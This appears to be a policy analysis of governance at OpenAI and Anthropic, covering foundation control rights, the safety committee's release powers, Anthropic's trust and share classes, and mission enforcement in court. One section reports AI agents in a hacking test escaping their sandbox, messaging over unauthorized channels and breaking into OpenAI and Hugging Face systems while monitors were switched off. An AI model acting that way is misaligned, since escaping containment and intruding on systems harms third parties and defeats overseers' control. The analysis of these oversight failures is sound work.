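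Paragraph 16 adds a conflict-of-interest policy and allows only independent directors on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, which excludes Altman. These rules do little about a director whom the board has already classed as independent despite an outside interest, and the Foundation's six approval rights do not cover contracts involving such interests.

The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* reports that state attorneys general, ten by the *Report Card*'s count, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinize OpenAI's conflicts and its executives' transactions before the company sells shares to the public.

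### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said that going public "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*, 2026). In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December 1, the company had moved its target from 2026 to the first half of 2027 (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026). It has reasons not to wait much longer, since its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion and investors have become harder to find. In September it sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and it has since cut both figures.

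A stock market listing would not cancel Class N rights, which do not depend on how many ordinary shares exist. For that reason, the law professor Michael Dorff thought before the restructuring that a special class of shares would give the nonprofit steadier control than a majority of ordinary shares, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

Issuing new shares would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and weaken its defense against stockholders who want to remove directors, but probably not by much. Selling $100 billion of new shares at OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce the stake to about 24%. The other stockholders would then need 88% of their combined votes to remove a director, down from 90%. Even if the Foundation paid for its entire $25 billion grant commitment by selling stock at that price, it would sell only about 2% of the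 company.

The greater risk is that the Foundation itself gives up its Class N rights. Paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock, and nine of that board's eleven directors also serve the company. New investors may dislike a charity that can replace the company's whole board, and could offer a higher price if the Foundation agreed to weaker rights. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that materially weakens Class N. This requirement doesn't mention relinquishing the shares, though that would probably count as a change of control. Notice gives the attorney general time to object, but paragraph 19 doesn't include a power to veto.

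Bracy and Aguilar say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, and that investors may not realize its directors could put safety ahead of the share price. Their coalition wants the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. It also worries about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from the most valuable newly public companies. Both this warning and the criticism that the Foundation is too weak can be right, because the criticism is mostly about everyday business and the warning is about the rare occasion when the Foundation might use its power.

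Investors might also learn things that the public cannot learn now, because a listed company must normally disclose large transactions with its directors and executives. Aprill says the law requires a company like OpenAI to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well it is governed. If it listed, OpenAI would probably count as a "controlled company", as Anthropic does, but putting an executive on its nominating committee, as Anthropic has done, would break paragraph 16 of its agreement with California.

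A stock market listing would ease some of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 and add others. Employees could eventually sell shares on any trading day, so dismissing the chief executive would no longer threaten their only chance to sell. But the share price would react within minutes, and investors who lost money could sue if they thought OpenAI had misled them. Directors would have to be ready to explain their decision as soon as they announced it.

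### How independent the Foundation is

Independent oversight depends first on who chooses the overseers, and the Foundation is weak on this point. Its board fills its own vacancies, and Altman is one of its eleven voting members. He also has a say in whether the Foundation keeps or replaces the directors who supervise him as chief executive. Stockholders cannot remove a Foundation director. If the other directors will not act, outsiders have to rely on a state attorney general and a court.

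The Foundation has much better access to information. The company must provide the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation also chooses every company director and can block a sale or a change of mission, but it has no direct say over ordinary business.

Nearly all the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, which gives it a reason to hesitate to restrain the company. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant, with its tenfold threshold, could bias the Foundation toward speed when caution would be safer for the public, including in decisions about whether to release a model. Kolter and Christiano, the only two Foundation directors without a vote on the company's board, both serve on the committee that makes release decisions.

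## A safety committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the part of the Foundation that can overrule the company on a single product. Peters reported in The Verge that OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay launches in September 2024, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano's arrival gave the committee a second AI researcher.

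If nobody has left since, three of the five members also vote on the company's board. That is still a better balance than on the full Foundation board. Assuming the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote there, compared with four on the full board. One of the other three members, D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

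### What the agreement gives the committee

Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. It bars them from weighing stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won. For directors who sit on both boards, it removes the conflict between their two sets of duties on these questions, at least in law.

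The rule stops directors from treating profit as a goal, but it does less to settle what they should decide. A director could argue in good faith that an early release serves the mission, because sales pay for safety research or because a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the director sought profit for its own sake or as a means to the mission.

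The committee belongs to the Foundation, which is legally separate from the company, so it needs a contract to bind the company. Paragraph 9 requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company must promptly send the contract, and any material amendment, to California's attorney general. Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither paragraph lets the attorney general veto a change. The nine people who sit on both boards could approve an amendment on behalf of both the Foundation and the company.

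Paragraph 11 gives the committee the power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and OpenAI checks each new model against them. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt the release even if the model is within those thresholds. Without this clause, the company could reduce the committee's power by loosening its own thresholds.

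The committee gets information in two ways. Under paragraph 10, its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever information the company regularly gives that board, plus anything more it gives the board about safety. If managers don't tell the board about a problem, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle the chair to hear of it. Under paragraph 13, the Foundation can ask for company staff, research and models, though the committee has to know enough to ask. The company cannot end that arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

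### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI staff first test the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Company leaders then brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee can ask for more data before what Kolter calls its "final review", when it can approve the release, attach conditions or stop it.

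Astra, a model OpenAI has since released, is an example of how much of this process outsiders can see. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework, and that it had paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1 it rated Astra critical, described the safeguards it was using and said it would release the model soon.

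The framework committed OpenAI to an update before any model reached that level, but OpenAI had not yet made one. The committee therefore had no written standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and independent judgment is most useful in such cases. Not For Private Gain also cites a report that Astra uses a technique making it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Accepting that tradeoff would be a safety decision by almost any definition.

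The dates of the committee's decisions on Astra are not public, though the dates of the company's decisions are. That September, Not For Private Gain said there was still little information about how the committee had exercised its rights, and asked OpenAI to publish when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed a release.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed models many other times. He also testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

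The informal delays may be more revealing. They suggest that OpenAI treats the committee's review as mandatory, since a company that saw it as a courtesy would have launched while the questions were still open.

Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's record, and the public cannot check the details. Not For Private Gain found nothing about when or why the committee used these powers. It is hard to say what the lack of pushback means without knowing which models the committee delayed and for how long. His testimony could mean that managers accepted a costly decision, or that the committee asked for another week of tests on a product with no fixed launch date.

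### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment. They shared information through channels OpenAI had not authorized and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. In a technical report that August, OpenAI described several chances its staff had had to prevent it.

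| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorized message channel and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | An alarm led responders to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5–6 | Agents had crashed an internal service and taken control of it | Took the service offline and closed the known gaps |
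| July 7 | No new finding | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm led responders to connect the agents with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | Preliminary findings | Told the public |
| July 23–25 | Further findings | Shut down the related family of models, then all training and use of the main model |

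On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, responders already knew which test was causing the trouble and decided to let it run. The July 7 decision is easier to defend, because staff had closed the gaps they knew about. But they restarted the tests without understanding that agents had been cooperating, so they had fixed the service without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

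OpenAI had also decided earlier not to run its monitoring software on the hacking tests. The software read the models' written reasoning during much of their training and flagged dangerous behavior. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the investigation.

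OpenAI has not said whether anybody told the committee about the warnings in May and June. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the events before the break-in. The committee would have had the authority to step in, because paragraph 9 covers the company's safety practices in developing models as well as in releasing them. But in the known routine, models go to the committee when they are close to release. The model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release review would have brought it to the committee.

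Kolter's right to information would probably not have helped either. A warning that failed to reach the people running the incident response is unlikely to have reached the company's board, and his right covers only what the board receives. The California agreement does not expressly require the company to report safety incidents to the committee, and sets no deadline for doing so. The committee can stop a dangerous release, but it depends on managers to notice and report dangerous work inside the company.

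### What the committee did afterward

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new restrictions on its research systems and their impact. Three days later, Fortune (2026) published a further statement from OpenAI saying that outside advisers were taking part in its review, which the committee was overseeing. On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. AI executives were demanding details sooner, Fortune reported, and Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating.

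The committee was an awkward choice to oversee this review alone, because its job includes reviewing the processes meant to keep OpenAI's model development safe, and those had failed. A thorough review would have to examine what the committee knew in May and June and whether it should have asked more questions. OpenAI did bring in other reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior. California's attorney general has also opened an inquiry, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

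The technical report's account of the initial response describes teams reporting regularly to executive leadership but doesn't mention the committee. Executives may simply have run the emergency while the committee received briefings, which is a normal division of work between managers and directors. The account doesn't show whether the committee changed any decision.

The company's own changes were substantial:

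- It now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in.
- For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, and on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
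- It put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost, until late August.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important because it makes stopping the default. Had it applied on June 27, and had the alarm counted as severe, the responders would have needed a reason to let the test continue rather than a reason to stop it. They could not have called the alarm false after tracing it to real activity. In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

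The committee's part in these changes is unclear. OpenAI mentioned oversight and briefings in its July statements, but didn't say in its August summary whether the committee will have a role in stopping or restarting a run. Being briefed on a decision gives the committee less power than approving it. Restarting the largest training run looks like one of the "actions relating to safety and security" that the committee has a right to approve, so it would be useful for OpenAI to say whether it asked for that approval.

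### Can five part-time directors do this job?

Critics mainly complain that the committee has too few people. All its members are part-time directors, and the Not For Private Gain campaign found no public evidence of staff working for the Foundation on oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires the campaign could identify work on grants and general operations. Musk's lawyer made the same point to the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. As of September, the Foundation also had no chief executive.

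OpenAI answers that the expertise is in the company. Kolter testified that about 200 people there work on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, and that other teams had taken over some of the research of two safety teams the company had dissolved. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a grantmaking organization.

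Two hundred people can run far more tests than a committee could commission, and paragraph 13 lets the Foundation use some of those employees. But they work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, whereas a company auditor, though paid by its client, uses its own accountants. The company can also reorganize these employees. The Preparedness team, one of the teams Kolter listed in May, no longer exists, and OpenAI has moved its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates the team's end to after the Hugging Face break-in, while the *Report Card* puts it just before.

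Three or four engineers on the committee's own staff, with access to incident records, could read the alarms and ask why a test was still running. They would not need to repeat the company's tests. On June 27, such a staff would have been more useful than another director.

Outsiders cannot say exactly what counts as "safety and security." Kolter reads the phrase broadly, telling the Associated Press that the committee's concerns go well beyond threats to human survival to "the entire swath" of safety issues. The article, carried by Fortune (2025), gives a chatbot that harms users' mental health as one example. But his reading does not bind the company, and a later chair could take a narrower view. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be a safety matter or an ordinary sale depending on the definition.

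The contract that creates the approval right probably settles some of this, but OpenAI hasn't published it or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. California's attorney general is entitled to the contract, so at least one official outside the company can compare the committee's rights with its conduct, but the public can't. When Christiano joined, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Kolter's two delays are the committee's most concrete results so far, and they don't meet that standard. OpenAI could easily fix this by naming the models and dates and publishing the clause that defines the committee's rights.

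## Control of the board by an independent trust

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is to choose directors, who supervise the managers. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot stop a release. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and reworked much of the structure around it before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. On paper the trust now controls a majority of the board, but it shares control of the deciding seat with the company's founders.

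### Trustees without a stake

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim rather than particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose matches the company's own. Trustees must combine the pursuit of profit with the mission and the interests of people the company affects. They could put investors first every time if they chose, whereas the OpenAI Foundation must serve only its mission.

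The trust has five seats with one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and since then the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has no vote on new trustees, whereas Sam Altman votes on who joins the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. The trust had three members in January 2026, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). One of the three members, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had just joined and was gone by October. In October the trustees were Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.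 The fifth seat was empty, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The four trustees have experience running or advising large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, was a trustee until April 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

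The trustees act through a single Class T share, which has no expiry date. It cannot be sold, and it pays nothing in dividends or if the company is bought or wound up. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" so that they could weigh the public's interests against stockholders'. The OpenAI Foundation lacks this insulation because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. But the Foundation can vote its 26% stake to defend the directors it chose, while Anthropic's trustees have no ordinary votes. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic pays the trust a modest amount for its expenses. The company therefore funds its own overseer, though choosing a few directors costs little.

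### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes five kinds of shares, including the trust's, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders | One per share on general matters, capped at 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
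| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

A majority of the seven co-founders decides how Founder LLC casts its 50.1% of the general vote, so four people can settle any general question put to stockholders. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. Each founder has about 240 million, so four of them together own about 6% of Anthropic. Issuing more stock does not reduce the 50.1%, and a founder who gives away nearly all of their own shares still has a vote in Founder LLC's decisions.

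If the founders cannot reach a majority, the company counts the share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public decides. In a yes-or-no vote among seven founders, this can happen only if someone abstains. It becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because six can split three to three.

### Seven seats on the board

Stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three of the seven directors. The Straits Times reports that these seats go to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person whom the draft filing did not name. The trust chooses three more directors on its own. It also nominates the seventh, who can join or be removed only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a compilation of press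 reports. Mowshowitz, who read the filing itself, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. Anthropic's summary says that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for such an exception.

The outcome of a disagreement between the trust and the founders depends on what they disagree about.

| Contested question | Who wins |
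|---|---|
| Who fills the trust's three seats | The trust |
| Who fills the three stockholder seats | The founders, if four of the seven agree |
| Who fills the seventh seat | Neither side alone, since each can block the other |
| A board vote that splits three to three | Whichever side the seventh director joins |
| A proposal put to stockholders | The founders |

The seventh director may be the most independent person in the structure, because once in office they can disappoint either side without losing the seat. But the trust cannot appoint anyone the committee rejects, so a candidate with a record of opposing the founders is unlikely to be chosen. If the two sides never agree, the seat could stay empty and the board could deadlock. A tied motion normally fails, but Anthropic's charter of March 2025 gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of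 interest. If the new charter keeps that clause, an empty seat would favor the founders.

The trust cannot directly order Dario Amodei's dismissal, so the board would have to vote on it. If he stayed out of the vote and the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust's three directors would face three others, and the motion would fail on a tie. If Daniela Amodei also stayed out, the trust's directors would win by three to two. The result could therefore depend on whether she may vote on her brother's dismissal, and the trustees would want to settle that question long before a crisis.

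Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's power over the board. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows this, and it covers Anthropic because the trust can elect most of its directors.

Directors also receive less guidance at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety questions, while Anthropic's must balance them against the mission and may decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

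### When the founders leave

The founders' special share begins to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC. Lichtenberg adds that this must last for 90 days. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Five of the seven would have to leave without successors before the share began to lapse. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left.

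After that, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Many companies once used such staggered boards against hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace all the directors at one meeting. Staggered boards also make it slower for ordinary stockholders to remove directors who are doing badly. The Class E shares, which give employees a part in the only vote that can change the trust, would expire along with the founders' share.

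### The stockholders' override

The lawyers who designed the trust let stockholders change it by an ordinary vote if the trustees agree, or by a large enough supermajority if they refuse. Morley and colleagues call the supermajority provision a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, and explain that the required supermajority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. They did not publish the figure.

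*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, by the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. If a modest majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust, it would keep its power to elect directors only as long as they did not object to how it used that power. Stein-Perlman did not claim that this was so, but he objected that Anthropic asked the public to rely on the trust without describing how it could be overridden.

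Stein-Perlman then ordered Anthropic's charter from Delaware, where company charters are public records, and wrote about it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (AI Lab Watch, June 2024). The charter did set thresholds. He found nothing alarming in it and counted that as slightly good news, but said his concerns remained in some form. He later tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable and turned to the trust's unfilled seats.

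By late 2025 there were two ways to override the trustees. The first took 85% of the voting stock, so anyone with more than 15% could block it. The second took three separate majorities: 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the first series of preferred stock (the kind that venture investors usually buy) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The seven founders hold almost equal stakes, so the second route needed six of them, since five would have had only about 71% of the founders' shares. Together, the founders could probably have blocked the first route too. Fried and Reiter put each founder's stake at slightly under 2% of the company, or nearly 14% in total, and the founders' share of the voting stock was larger because some big investors held shares without votes.

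Even before the listing, investors could not remove the trust unless the founders largely agreed. Fried and Reiter saw this possibility, but they expected later fundraising to shrink the founders' stakes and make the override easier for outside investors to use.

An override still exists after the listing. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The old formula must have changed, because it counted votes by class of preferred stock, and none of the five classes is preferred. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity, so the founders now seem to need the support of the employees who have pledged the most. This is a real but unusual check, and it is hard to say how demanding it is without the exact threshold.

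Outside investors have lost most of their role, because Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the general vote and no supermajority that counts those votes can form without the founders. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, described the structure as it stood in June. By November, the company's managers and staff, whom the trust is supposed to help supervise, were the people best placed to remove it.

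### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter think some kind of override is essential. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who, like the trustees, choose their own successors and can override investors. They find that only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests.

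When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board with a majority of independent directors who would pick their own successors. These directors protected the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides settled their differences privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

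Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of its market value over the following months, many times what Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute cannot explain the whole loss, because within the same six months investors learned of Unilever's bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK, and many of them disliked it.

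The directors also lost on their own terms. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, in Israel and in the territories it controls, which was what they had tried to end. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and set back their own cause. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, after which safety-minded researchers eventually left to start rival companies. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.)

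Fried and Reiter argue that both kinds of harm are less likely if a supermajority of investors can dismiss the trustees. They expect trustees who know they can be removed to push the company some way toward its mission but avoid open conflict with investors. They also expect that investors would not use this power if humanity really were in danger, for fear of public criticism or government intervention. They concede that trustees who are careful not to provoke investors may do too little.

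The ice cream case supports Fried and Reiter's argument less well than they suggest. Unilever could not dismiss the independent directors, yet it defeated them within a year because it controlled the business they were trying to direct. An override might have ended the quarrel sooner and spared investors some losses, but it would not have helped the directors' cause. OpenAI's board also had formal authority without control of the assets, and it lost in a similar way when its staff and main computing supplier sided against it. Both cases are closer to Stein-Perlman's worry than to Fried and Reiter's, since he warned that the real balance of power inside an AI company may not match the one on paper.

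The two sides differ most over what investors would do when a danger is uncertain but avoiding it would certainly cost money. Most safety decisions are like this. A board might delay a model because it sees a 5% chance that the model could help someone cause a disaster, while the investors might think the chance is nearer zero. If the investors then removed the trustees, they would think they were correcting a mistake, not endangering humanity, and Fried and Reiter's assurance about real danger would not apply.

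### What the trustees can see

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably needed for the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major transactions. Fried and Reiter put the notice period at five days, which is enough time to object but hardly enough to investigate a complicated merger.

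At OpenAI, the Foundation's own board settles disputes about whether a request is reasonable. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker position because the company can invoke the exceptions itself, though they could respond by replacing the three directors they control outright. Much also depends on whether the trustees ask, since part-time trustees with no technical specialist among them may not know which test results or internal reports to request.

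Outsiders have little power over the trustees. The trustees' agreement with Anthropic lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust's terms in court. It gives no such right to the public, whom the trust is meant to protect. Because the trust is not a charity, state attorneys general do not supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation.

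### How the trust has used its power

The trust gained its powers in stages, starting with the right to choose one of five directors. AI Lab Watch dated the final stage to November 2024, when the trust would have the right to choose a majority. The trust did not announce a majority until about 17 months later, when it appointed Narasimhan on April 14, 2026. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects most of the board.

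The qualification is needed because Fried and Reiter count Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among the four trust-appointed directors that month, alongside Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the software executive Jay Kreps. On that count, the trust's majority depended on her. Since the listing she has held one of the stockholder seats, so the trust's places no longer need to include a founder. This is an improvement, although the founders gained their say over the seventh seat at the same time.

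Appointing directors is the trustees' only power, and they gave up some of it by leaving seats empty for more than a year while the company was making large decisions. The delay does not prove that the trustees were weak, because good candidates for a board like this are scarce and three independent directors can influence a company without a majority. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement had not yet faced a real test.

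Anthropic's most consequential safety decision since its listing came on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it would not slow down on its own, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The delay went further than that position, though forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

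The trustees' part in the pause, if any, is not public. They may have asked for it, heard about it beforehand or learned of it when the public did. The chief executive wanted the pause and would have had the ordinary authority to order it, so the episode is little evidence of whether the trust can restrain him. A harder case would come in January if the founders wanted to start training and the trust's three directors thought the security work was unfinished. Those three would need the seventh director to vote with them.

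## Enforcing the mission in court and through attorneys general

If a hybrid company's directors neglect its mission and the foundation or trust above them does nothing, someone has to take them to court, and very few people can. Stockholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's duties, a donor can sometimes sue over a charitable gift, and an attorney general can sue to protect a charity's assets. All three routes exist at OpenAI, which began as a charity. Anthropic never was one, so enforcing its mission in court depends on its stockholders.

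### What stockholders can enforce

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. A director who reads the safety tests, has no personal interest in the decision and then votes for the faster release has almost certainly complied.

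Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a personal interest, so a director whose wealth rises with the share price can still be "disinterested" when weighing that price against the public's safety. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from paying damages for failing to balance competing interests, so a plaintiff could realistically hope only for a court order.

To sue, stockholders must also together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is about $25 billion. A listing would lower OpenAI's threshold to $2 million. Anthropic is already listed, so a pension fund or a group of wealthy individuals could quickly buy enough of its shares to meet the requirement.

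The OpenAI Foundation easily meets the threshold, but nine of its eleven directors sit on the board they would be voting to sue. It could also replace that board's directors without going to court.

Customers and the public cannot sue under this law, because directors owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product can still sue over the injury, but not over neglect of the mission. Only investors can sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance the mission properly, even though the mission is to benefit humanity. Investors could also use the same duty to argue that the board gave them too little, since the board must weigh their financial interests.

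No stockholder is known to have won a suit over the balancing duty since Delaware created the PBC in 2013. OpenAI's charter adds a stricter rule for safety and security issues, on which directors may consider only the mission. A stockholder might argue that breaking this rule violates the charter itself, and that the 2% threshold does not apply. That argument appears untested, and directors could still answer that they thought the release served the mission.

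The reporting duty is weak too. Delaware requires a PBC to send a statement only to its stockholders, and only every two years, unless its charter or bylaws require more. Ebrahim (2026) writes that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to its stockholders and the public, which is more than Delaware requires by default. OpenAI's duty to report to the public every year comes from its agreements with the attorneys general.

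### Musk's suit as a donor

A donor can instead complain that a charity took money for one purpose and used it for another. Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in February 2018, made this complaint in a lawsuit he filed in August 2024 against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, a third of it in rent for its offices, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He said he gave it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and publish its technology as open source. If he did, OpenAI held the money in a charitable trust and had to use it for the purpose he specified. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. In March 2025, when the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion, she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's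 *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In January 2026 she left the question for trial.

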